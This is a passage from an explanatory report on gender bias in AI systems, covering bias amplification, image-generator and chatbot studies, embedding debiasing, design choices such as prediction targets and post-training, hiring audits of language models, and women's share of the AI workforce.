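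0.67² + 0.33² = 0.56, or 56% of the time

Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours always answering "woman". Clear pictures reduce this bias. If the program recognises the person's gender in half of the pictures and guesses "woman" in the rest, it will label 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the people as women.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured almost exactly this result in *Men Also Like Shopping*, using about 60,000 photographs of people doing 212 activities. In the training pictures, 33% of the cooks were men. When the trained model labelled new pictures, which should have had a similar mix, it identified only 16% of the cooks as men. For the activity "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. For "tuning", which was already 88% male, it rose to 100%.

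Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender had made up at least 70% of the training examples. This fits the explanation, since guessing the majority gender helps little when men and women appear about equally often.

Zhao and colleagues cut the average amplification by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by adjusting the model's answers as a group so that each activity's gender ratio stayed close to the ratio in the training data. But the share of men among the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Even a perfect correction of this kind would have raised it to just 33%, the share in the training data, because the method aims to reproduce that data, including any inequality or distortion in it.

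### Translations and pictures

Translation often forces a system to choose a gender. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", so a system that gives a single English translation of a sentence about a doctor has to pick one. If "he" is even slightly more likely, a system that always picks the most likely word will write "he" for every doctor. *Exploring gender biases in ML and AI academic research* (2022), a review of 120 papers, reports that translation systems used "he" for doctors and pilots and "she" for nurses and flight attendants. Those findings predate current systems, which may handle such sentences differently, for example by offering both translations.

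More recent studies have tested picture generators. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested 30 professions, and three of the four models drew chief executives, pilots and scientists mostly as men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. They asked for 20 occupations in five wordings, none mentioning gender, and used software to classify the people in the pictures. One researcher checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the software on 48.

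Across these 20 occupations, women's share of the real US workforce averages about 50%. The pictures looked very different:

| Version | Pictures showing men | Average distance from an even split | Women's average shortfall compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points |
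| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points |

Whether the newest of these models is fairer than the oldest depends on the standard. Of the four, 3 Medium clearly matches the workforce most closely. But it is no closer to an even split than version 1.5, because it draws more women in jobs that women mostly do and fewer in some that men mostly do. For example, 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80% to 88% in the earlier versions and 91% of actual US pilots.

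The models can't only be exaggerating the real division of labour, because that would turn a mostly female occupation into an almost entirely female one. Women made up only 31% of the hair stylists that Stable Diffusion XL drew, compared with 92% of hair stylists in the United States. They made up 22% of the social workers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew, compared with 82% in reality. These models seem to have a general bias towards drawing men as well as stereotypes about particular jobs. This may be because the training pictures contained more men overall, but Gupta and Brown didn't examine those pictures.

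Not every image model has this preference. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 3,200 pictures from phrases such as "a person" and "someone". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men. Both models still defaulted to white people, who made up more than 96% of the people each one drew.

The direction of gender bias has changed in text models too. The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI* reports that GPT-2 associated software engineers mainly with men, but GPT-4 associated them mainly with women. The stereotype in human writing hadn't reversed in the four years between those models, so OpenAI must have changed something in how it built or trained them. Gao and colleagues' hiring tests suggest the same.

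### Do women who ask for help get simpler replies?

A stereotype might also affect how a model answers the person using it. Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested this in *It's How You Ask*, using 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each request. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed these features and was more direct. The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small version of Llama.

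The woman-associated requests produced simpler and less formal replies, with shorter words and a lower reading level. The effect was strongest for emails and job applications and weaker for resignation letters, perhaps because there were only 27 of those letters. The replies did not differ significantly in politeness or how confident they sounded, according to the researchers' measures.

Van Koevering and Field conclude that simple mirroring of the user's style can't account for the results, because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies, and usually much less. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, since the figure measures variation among all the replies to one type of request, not how much of the gap between the two versions mirroring explains. A model could also respond to a chatty tone that measures such as word length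 don't capture.

Another part of the experiment makes it doubtful that the models were guessing the user's gender. When the researchers told the models to sign off with a common woman's or man's name, the name had almost no effect. If the models wrote simpler replies because they took the user for a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too. The models may respond only to hedging and informality, whoever is writing. In that case the problem resembles disparate impact, and men who write the same way would get the same simpler replies.

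It is also unclear how much worse off these users are. A plain email is often better than an elaborate one. Van Koevering told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that an AI judge usually chose the reply to the man-associated request as the more authoritative and competent one, but human colleagues might judge differently. The rewritten requests also contained more features such as hedges and tag questions than most real requests do. In a large collection of real requests, hedges appeared about 5% of the time and tag questions less than 1%, so the differences in everyday use are probably smaller.

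### Removing gender from embeddings

If gender is a direction in a word embedding, it seems possible to remove it. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and calculated the direction that best captured the difference between them. They then removed that direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition. If w is the word's list of numbers and g is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new list is:

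w − (w · g)g

In the toy example, subtracting "he" from "she" gives (0, 4, −4), and removing that direction from "nurse" changes it from (6, 3, 1) to (6, 2, 2). "Nurse" is now equally similar to "she" and "he", at 0.64. The method does not change "mother" and "father", because gender is part of their meaning. In the full embedding, the method reduced stereotyped analogies while preserving useful ones.

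In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the stereotype survived the correction. They took the 500 words with the strongest female lean and the 500 with the strongest male lean in the original embedding, leaving out words gendered by definition. They then used an algorithm to sort the corrected versions of these words into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% by chance.

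The stereotype survives correction because "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The correction makes each word equally distant from "she" and "he", but it hardly changes the distances between the words themselves. In another test, a program learned from 1,000 corrected words which ones had originally leaned female, then classified 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg found similar results for a method that tries to isolate gender during training instead of removing it afterwards.

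For a hiring tool, these leftover groupings matter more than the famous analogies. A résumé scorer that has learned to prefer a few male-associated words can extend the preference to similar words, even if those words are no closer to "he" than to "she". The similar words then act as proxies for gender, as columns in a table of applicants can. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, for example that "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", but their correction mainly addressed the direct ones.

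The method doesn't transfer easily to current language models, in which the numbers that represent a word change with the surrounding text. Van Koevering and Field tried a related technique on a small Llama model. They found a direction that separated the requests associated with women from those associated with men, and pushed the model along that direction as it generated text. Only a narrow range of adjustments produced coherent text, because the features they wanted to change were entangled with others that the model needed.

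### Does model-written text make the next model worse?

Developers train new models partly on text and pictures from the web, which now include the output of older models. If those models exaggerate a stereotype, later ones might learn the exaggerated version and exaggerate it further. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it by training a model on an earlier model's output.

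How much the bias grows from one model to the next depends heavily on how much human-made data remains in the training mix. Suppose that, in the cooking example, each model recognises gender in half of the pictures and defaults to "woman" in the rest. If each new model were trained only on pictures labelled by the previous one, the share of cooks labelled as women would rise from 67% to 84%, then to 92% and 96%. But if 80% of the training pictures still had accurate human labels, the share would level off at about 85%, barely above the first model's 84%.

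Models could also be biased in different directions. If one draws mostly women and another mostly men, their pictures will partly cancel out in a later training set. Developers can also filter the data or correct the model afterwards. Gupta and Brown's pictures became more male up to Stable Diffusion XL and then less male, which doesn't look like a bias steadily reinforcing itself. But this is weak evidence, because the developers changed many other things between versions.

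There is better evidence that distorted portrayals affect people, who write the text that future models will learn from. Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment with 459 Americans, some of whom searched Google for images of occupations, uploaded one for each occupation and estimated the average age of people who do that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Some of this gap reflects beliefs that people already held, since a comparison group that searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, also guessed lower ages for jobs they associated with women, though the gap was only 2.15 years.

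The experiment measured people's estimates right after they saw the pictures, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or changes what they write or whom they hire. Walsh reports for UC Berkeley that Delecourt, one of the researchers, believes such portrayals could be widening gaps in the labour market. Van Koevering and Field suggest another possible loop, in which women get better replies from chatbots when they write more directly, and so learn to write that way or use chatbots less at work. They propose following users over time to find out.

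## How much comes from design choices rather than data?

Developers' choices can create, enlarge or remove a bias even when the data stay the same. The clearest case is a healthcare program that understated Black patients' needs because its developers had it predict costs instead of illness. Bias also depends on how small a model is, which genders it can name and how developers tune it after initial training. In language models that judge job applicants, tuning seems to have strengthened an existing preference for women rather than reversed a preference for men.

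### The argument about data

In June 2020, a program called PULSE, which makes blurry pictures of faces sharp, turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. In the argument that followed, recounted by The Gradient, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and blamed a photo collection made up mainly of white people. He said the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on photos from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, objected that the harms couldn't be reduced to the dataset. LeCun replied that he had never called data the only cause, and listed four others: the features, the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. He still thought data was the main cause in modern systems, because they learn their own features instead of using ones that people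 design.

Training the program on photos from Senegal, as in LeCun's example, would change whose faces it gets wrong. But a program that fills in missing detail with whatever is most common would still fail people who are rare in its training data, so the example doesn't show that data alone causes the bias.

Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed to the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. Suppose a program must give one brightness value for a face it can't make out, and 75 of its 100 training faces have a brightness of 200 and the other 25 have a brightness of 100. If training minimises the squared error, the best answer is the mean, 175. If it minimises the absolute error, the best answer is the median, 200, and the darker faces have no influence. El Mhamdi was right that the loss function can change the result even when the data stay the same,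 but he had suggested that the median would let more people look Black, and in this example it does the opposite.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, made the general argument that bias comes from a model's design as well as its data, and that some designs are better than others. Part of her argument, as *Bias in the Machine?* summarises it, is that fixing the data requires developers to know in advance which traits matter and to have complete, reliable labels for them, and they can rarely do either. The pymetrics records, for example, lacked gender for more than half of the applicants.

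A developer can instead change what training rewards. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* describes building a fairness measure into the loss function, for example:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ, the weight on fairness. Suppose one model has an error of 10% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error of 11% and a gap of 4 points. With λ at zero, training selects the first model. With λ at 0.2, the error plus λ times the gap is 12.4 for the first model and 11.8 for the second, so training selects the second. This method doesn't require a balanced dataset, but the training examples still need group labels, so gender has to be recorded.

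### What to predict

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The study concerns race, not gender, but it isolates the effect of one design choice unusually well. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It didn't use race, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

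The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy at that task would have found nothing wrong. The researchers then trained new models on the same patients' records and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14% of those with the highest scores in the model that predicted costs, and 27% in the one that predicted active chronic conditions. Working with the program's manufacturer, the researchers found that a target combining costs and health reduced the bias by 84%.

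The data played a part in this case, since the cost records reflected unequal access to care. But the same hospitals held records of illness, which the developers could have used from the start. Women could face a similar problem wherever a convenient measure understates what they need or can do, as Meta employees who had taken leave allege activity data does. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* advises developers to ask at the outset whether their framing of a problem will harm a particular group. Answering that requires knowing the subject well, because a cost looks like a neutral number.

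### What a smaller model forgets

Developers often compress models to make them run faster or fit on a phone. One method, pruning, sets the least important of a model's numbers to zero. For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues pruned models that judged whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Overall accuracy barely changed, but errors rose disproportionately for groups that were rarely blond in the training photos, such as men (blond men made up less than 1% of the collection).

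A model can get much worse for a small group while its average accuracy barely changes. Suppose 85 of 10,000 test photos show blond men, and pruning the model raises its error rate on those photos from 40% to 60%. That adds 17 mistakes, which lowers overall accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that pruning had done almost no harm.

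Hooker gives two other examples of choices that can affect rare groups, which are how long to train and whether to use differential privacy. A model tends to learn common patterns first, so stopping early can leave it worse at rare ones. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the model and adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns that thousands of records repeat, but it may miss a pattern found in only a few. A hospital that protects its patients' privacy this way could make its model less accurate for patients who are rare in its data.

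Some technical choices matter less. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compared versions of E5, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers, for use in job recommendations. Further training the base version on yes-or-no examples lowered a measure of gender bias across 28 professions by 0.012, but the 95% interval included no change. The paper tested the larger versions only after further training, so their results don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

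### Which genders a system can name

A gender classifier whose only outputs are "female" and "male" will misclassify every non-binary person, no matter how many photographs it is trained on. In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial classifiers on 2,450 Instagram photos that people had labelled with their own gender. On average, the classifiers were right about 98% of women and men who weren't labelled as transgender, 87% of trans women, 71% of trans men, and none of the people who described themselves as non-binary, agender or genderqueer.

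More varied photos might reduce the errors on trans men and women, but the systems misclassify every non-binary person because their designers allowed only two answers, male and female. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition and found that about 95% treated gender as having two categories. Adding a third category wouldn't necessarily help, because a photograph doesn't show how someone identifies. Google instead removed gender labels from its image-recognition service in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender classification from its face service.

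Language models have no fixed list of genders, but they can still treat genders inconsistently. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally rated applicants with "they/them" pronouns as the best qualified, but showed no clear pattern when deciding whether to hire them. The paper suggests that the models may not have fully understood the pronouns.

### Voices and personalities

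Companies choose a digital assistant's voice; training data doesn't determine it. UNESCO's *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019) criticised the main assistants for using female voices by default and for responding to abuse with apologies or flirtation. Its title was once Apple's Siri's reply to users who called it a sexist insult. UNESCO argued that such designs lead people to see women as obliging helpers. The companies had pointed to research showing that customers preferred female voices.

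By the time UNESCO published its report, Apple had given Siri a more neutral reply to the insult. In 2021 Apple stopped defaulting to a female voice for new English-speaking users and asked them to choose one. Amazon added a male-sounding voice for Alexa that year but kept the female one as the default. These changes show that a company can easily remove such a stereotype. Whether the changes affected how anyone treats women is much less certain, since the argument about harm rested mainly on what such voices might teach people.

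### How ratings change a language model

Post-training usually has several stages. The model first learns to imitate written examples of good answers. It then learns from pairs of answers in which raters have marked one as better. In the last stage, it may get rewards for solving problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. Developers choose the examples, the raters' instructions and the rewards, so post-training involves both design choices and data.

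A formula for preference training shows how it can suppress, reverse or hide what a model learned earlier. If training reaches its ideal result, the odds that the model gives answer A and not answer B become:

new odds = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) ÷ β)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model calls a doctor "she" 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25. If raters slightly prefer "she", so that the last part of the formula equals 2, the model will use "she" 33% of the time and its stereotype will be weaker. If that part equals 8, the figure rises to 67% and the model's preference reverses. If the two answers get equal scores, the odds don't change, so the model's original preference can survive in situations that raters never thought to score.

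The best-known evidence of hidden bias concerns race. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes experiments by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, who gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The models attached old negative stereotypes to writers of African American English, although they described Black people favourably when asked about them directly. Something similar might explain why, in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, wording associated with women affected the models' responses but women's names hardly did. Post-training could have removed the effect of names but not the effect of wording, but Van Koevering and Field didn't test the models before post-training.

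### One model at each stage

Outsiders usually can't see a model before its post-training, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 3 models at every stage of training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four versions of a small OLMo 3 model write stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender. They then used another model to classify each main character's gender.

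After the first stage of tuning, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times those in the untuned model, rising to 2.77 times after the second stage and 3.14 times after the third. But occupational stereotypes remained, with carpenters and mechanics the least likely to be women. Multiplying all the odds by the same number would raise the share of women in every occupation but keep the occupations in the same order. If the untuned model made 5% of carpenters, 50% of doctors and 90% of nurses women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would turn those shares into 14%, 76% and 97%, so most carpenters would still be men.

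Most of the increase came at the first stage, and part of it may be due to a difference in prompts. Gadhia and colleagues asked the tuned models to write a story, but gave the untuned one an opening to continue because it couldn't follow instructions. The three tuned versions received the same instructions, so they are easier to compare, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

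The researchers also looked for the cause in the first stage's 2.1 million training examples. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, so simple counts can't explain the shift. The examples may still be the cause, because a few thousand conversations about treating women fairly could influence a model more than their share of the words suggests.

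Post-training also affected stories in which the researchers stated the character's gender, making those about men much more varied in content. Stories about women, which were more varied to begin with, gained much less variety after the first stage and showed no significant gain after the later ones.

### Before and after, in hiring

The same comparison can test an explanation for the reversal in hiring audits. Gao and colleagues suggested that early models reproduced a preference for men learned from text, and that later post-training pushed models towards favouring women. They also noted that models favouring white names tended to favour men, which is consistent with a shared cause. But the correlation is imperfect, since Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no significant racial gap. All the models in their audit, including GPT-3.5-turbo, had already had post-training,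 so the audit can't show what any of them had learned from text alone.

Two experiments have compared models' hiring decisions before and after this stage. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested ten matched pairs of models on 177 occupations. Each model chose between two applicants whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten pairs on 76 occupations, but signalled gender with names.

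The first experiment seems to show a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, to roughly five times its original size, whereas Bone and colleagues found an increase of 1.1 percentage points. But the results are closer when converted to the same scale, the change in an applicant's chance of selection if she is a woman and the two applicants are otherwise evenly matched:

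| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | +0.6 points | +3.2 points |
| Bone and colleagues | +2.0 points | +3.1 points |

The two teams nearly agree about the tuned models and differ mainly about the untuned ones. The larger preference is still small, because it is only five times a very small one.

Much of the 396% increase in the weight on gender in Wang and colleagues' experiment may come from the models learning to use everything in the résumé. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random and hardly responded to gender or qualifications. Post-training made the weight on gender about 5 times as large, but it also made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, gender counted for only about 10% to 50% more than before.

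The effect of post-training on gender varied widely between models. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, the advantage for women grew in four of the ten families, shrank in three and stayed about the same in the others. It rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points in Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, and excluding that model lowers the average increase from 1.1 points to 0.5. The effect on age was more consistent, with eight of the ten families becoming less favourable to applicants over 40. The average shift against these applicants was 3.6 points.

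Neither experiment supports the idea that post-training turned a preference for men into one for women. Before post-training, Wang and colleagues' models slightly favoured women on average, and none of Bone and colleagues' ten models favoured men. This matches the evidence on employers. A review of 169 field experiments, which Wang and colleagues use as their human benchmark, found that women got 4% more positive responses than men. The explanation could still be right about GPT-3.5-turbo, because all the untuned models in these experiments are newer and may have learned from different text. Only OpenAI could check this, by running the test on the version of GPT-3.5-turbo from before post-training.

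*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which are programs trained on ratings to score answers during post-training. They didn't share a direction of gender bias, although their training data partly overlapped. If raters everywhere rewarded answers that favoured women, one would expect all five to share that preference. One model looked almost unbiased on one test but strongly preferred stereotypes on another.

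Wang and colleagues found that in the safety examples used to tune OLMo 3, conversations supporting equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender. After post-training, models favoured women and Black applicants more, but they also penalised disabled applicants more. This suggests that models come to favour the groups whose equal treatment is supported most often in their training examples. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since it rests on three groups and one set of examples.

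A model's portrayal of women can change without changing which job candidates it favors. Bone and colleagues found that a larger OLMo model favored women by 2.3 to 2.6 points at every stage of training, even though the smaller OLMo 3 had put more women in its stories. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that tuning generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers but left the order of demographic groups much the same.

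### Stereotypes about invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs biased data about a group to treat it unequally. They asked models to fill jobs in an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The researchers then told it whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the researchers didn't tell the model this.

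If the first Tufa a model picks as a doctor does well, the model tends to choose a Tufa for the next similar job, although a Weki would have done just as well. After a few rounds, the model's own choices have produced accurate evidence that Tufas make good doctors, but hardly any evidence about the other groups.

Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes, such as those like doctor and those like janitor, and measured how unevenly each group was spread across them. If p is the share of a group's jobs that fall in each class, then:

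segregation = 2 − average over groups of (−Σ p log₂ p)

The score is 0 if every group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group's jobs are split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring scored 0.25 rather than 0 because each group got only a few jobs. People who played the same game scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to complete segregation. Newer and larger models generally scored higher than their predecessors, even though they did better on a standard test of bias.

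The groups usually ended up in different jobs each time the researchers restarted the game, so the models weren't just reacting to the sound of the names. Their goal also didn't discourage segregation, because when every group has a 90% chance of success, any way of filling the 40 jobs produces 36 successes on average. But the same habit led to mistakes in a version where the groups did differ. Two models identified the best group for a type of job only 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

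The experiment shows that a model can form a stereotype about a group without any biased training data about it. Training data may still have played a part, because the models may have learned from human writing to generalise about groups. The setting also made group membership unusually important. When the researchers used a similar task about resettling refugees and added each person's age and education, most models segregated the groups less. Most résumé screeners get no feedback on how their choices turned out, so this process would matter more for an AI agent that hires repeatedly and remembers the results.

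Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. Adding diversity to their goal worked much better, and nearly all the models then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would have. Wu and colleagues warn that adding this goal could reduce the number of successful hires if groups differ in, for example, education.

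## Does it matter who builds the systems?

Women hold between an eighth and a third of AI jobs, depending on the definition, and many critics see this as one reason AI systems treat women worse. In the most direct test of this idea, about 400 programmers built models for the same task. The experiment found no evidence that women wrote less biased code than men, and most of the bias came from the training data. But the programmers couldn't choose what to build or whether to release it. In medicine, at least, there is good evidence that inventors' sex affects which problems they work on.

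### How many women work in AI?

Recent estimates range from 13% to 34%, mainly because researchers count different groups. The newest come from an August 2026 LinkedIn report on roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries (Carrier Management, 2026). According to The Persistent, LinkedIn counts a firm as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly about AI. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) gives the report's figures on US hiring.

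Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also uses LinkedIn profiles, but identifies authors and inventors by the research and models they have produced. *AI's Missing Link* (2024), from the European think tank Interface, draws on public career profiles and job postings. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* compiles figures from many sources, including an official US survey of new doctorates.

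| Group | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, US, 2025 | 34.3% | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors, US, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| AI jobs at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% | Carrier Management |
| New hires into AI jobs, US, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| AI professionals worldwide, 2024 | 22% | Interface |
| New hires as "member of technical staff", US, 2025 | 18% | WomenTech Network |
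| New doctorates in AI research, US, 2024 | 17.3% | WomenTech Network |
| AI executives at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% | Carrier Management |

Many AI laboratories give their researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff." Fortune (2026) reports that these jobs typically pay about $245,000 a year.

The definition of an AI degree affects women's measured share almost as much as the definition of an AI job does. The 17.3% figure for doctorates represents 51 women out of 295 people. Stanford HAI puts women's share of US doctorates in AI software at 31%, but its category also includes subjects such as programming and applied mathematics.

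The data have weaknesses too. The OECD's *LinkedIn data* explains that LinkedIn members list their own skills, so the figures miss people who leave out skills they have. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) suggests that women may under-report AI skills. Interface's data supplier guesses gender from first names, using a model trained on social security records that is probably less reliable for names that are rare in those records.

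Even with perfect data, an industry can do well on women's share of AI jobs and badly on the gender gap in AI skills. In 2022 women were 40% of AI professionals in education but only 25% in technology and media, according to figures WomenTech Network compiles. Yet the OECD reports that education has an unusually large gender gap in AI engineering skills. Both can be true because most people who work in education are women. Suppose an industry employs 70,000 women and 30,000 men, and 400 of the women and 600 of the men are AI specialists. Women are 40% of the specialists, but a man in the industry is 3.5 times as likely as a woman to be an AI specialist.

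Estimates of the trend also differ. Stanford HAI describes women's share of AI professionals as mostly flat since 2016, while the World Economic Forum (2025) reports that women's share of people listing AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025. At that pace, it would reach half in about 2049. But among members of technical staff, who hold some of the most influential jobs, women's share fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% in May 2026. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) finds that across the European Union, the more specialised the AI job, the fewer women hold it.

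### From workforce to product

*Discriminating Systems*, a 2019 report by Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, is the best-known argument that these numbers affect the products. It argued that discrimination inside the AI industry and discrimination by its systems are one problem. In its account, a mostly white and male workforce builds systems that suit people like itself, and the people those systems harm are often the people the industry excludes. The report called on companies to change pay, promotion and the distribution of power, and warned that a narrow focus on "women in tech" would mainly help white women.

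There are at least four ways in which a workforce could have this effect:

1. Builders choose problems that affect people like themselves and neglect others.
2. They try out a product on themselves and their colleagues, so a system can seem to work if it handles their faces and voices.
3. They are quicker to notice failures that affect people like themselves.
4. They decide whether a known failure is serious enough to stop a release.

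The effect of informal testing is easy to calculate. Microsoft's gender classifier misclassified about 21% of darker-skinned women in the *Gender Shades* audit. If n such women on a team each try the product once, the chance that at least one of them sees it fail is:

1 − (1 − 0.21)ⁿ

Suppose a system fails on 21% of darker-skinned women and a team tests it only on its own members. The chance that the team sees such a failure is zero if it includes no darker-skinned women, 21% if it includes one, about 50% with three and about 90% with ten. Testing the system on 100 photos of darker-skinned women would produce about 21 failures, whoever ran the test. A varied team is therefore a poor substitute for a proper test, although someone still has to recognize the need to collect those photos.

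### An experiment with 400 programmers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether programmers' gender and race affect the bias in their code. About four-fifths of the participants were taking a machine-learning course at a large university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers. Of the course participants, 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

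Each programmer had to write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application, and then apply it to 20,000 new people. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score, an advantage employers rarely have.

The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help | Effect compared with skewed data and no help |
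|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | (comparison group) |
| Representative | None | Less bias |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, but mostly not through less bias |
| Skewed | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting skewed data | Less bias among programmers who understood the guide, but most didn't follow it |

The conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* describes the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Such a sample creates bias even if the programmer isn't prejudiced. Suppose women and men in the population both average 250 points, but the sample has few high-scoring women, so the women in it average 230 while the men still average 250. A program that fits the sample well will predict, on average, 20 points less for a woman than for a man.

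Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. But about a third of the benefit of better data came through the programmers. Those who received better data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to rewards for good performance, which the researchers also varied at random. Good data evidently made extra work seem more worthwhile. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the programmers, since a company that supplies poor data may also get less careful work.

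The reminder had a less obvious effect. One common measure of a program's inaccuracy has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Here bias is how far the predictions for a group are off on average, and variance is how much the individual errors scatter around that average. Suppose a program underrates women by 5 points on average and its errors have a variance of 144. Its average squared error for women is 25 + 144 = 169. If a reminder makes the programmer more careful and the variance falls to 100, the average squared error falls to 125, but the program still underrates women by 5 points. Cowgill and colleagues found that the reminder worked mainly by reducing variance. A company that sent its engineers such reminders and measured only accuracy could wrongly conclude that it had dealt with the bias.

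To measure gender bias directly, the researchers ran a paired audit of each program. They found no evidence that women, minority programmers, or programmers who showed weaker stereotypes about gender and careers on an Implicit Association Test wrote less biased programs. Only 29% of the participants, or about 115 people, were women, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. About 5% were Black or Latino, too few to conclude much about them.

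The programmers' gender did matter when the researchers averaged the predictions of two programs. Two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes, while a man's and a woman's were about equally accurate but made different ones. If each program's errors have a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged errors is:

σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

If the errors in each program's predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging the predictions of two men's programs lowers it only to 9.5 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's programs lowers it to 7.1 if their errors are uncorrelated. This is an argument for mixed teams on grounds of accuracy, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that the programs share. If both underrate women by 5 points because they learned from the same skewed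 data, so will their average. Most companies also don't have employees write rival programs and average the predictions, and the experiment didn't test whether women and men who write one program together get the same benefit.

The experiment tested only part of the argument in *Discriminating Systems*. The researchers chose the problem and supplied the data, and nobody had to decide whether to release a product. The experiment mainly tested whether women are better than men at noticing and correcting a bias in data they are given. No comparable experiment seems to have followed, so the finding rests on one prediction task that predates the current language models.

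### What inventors choose to invent

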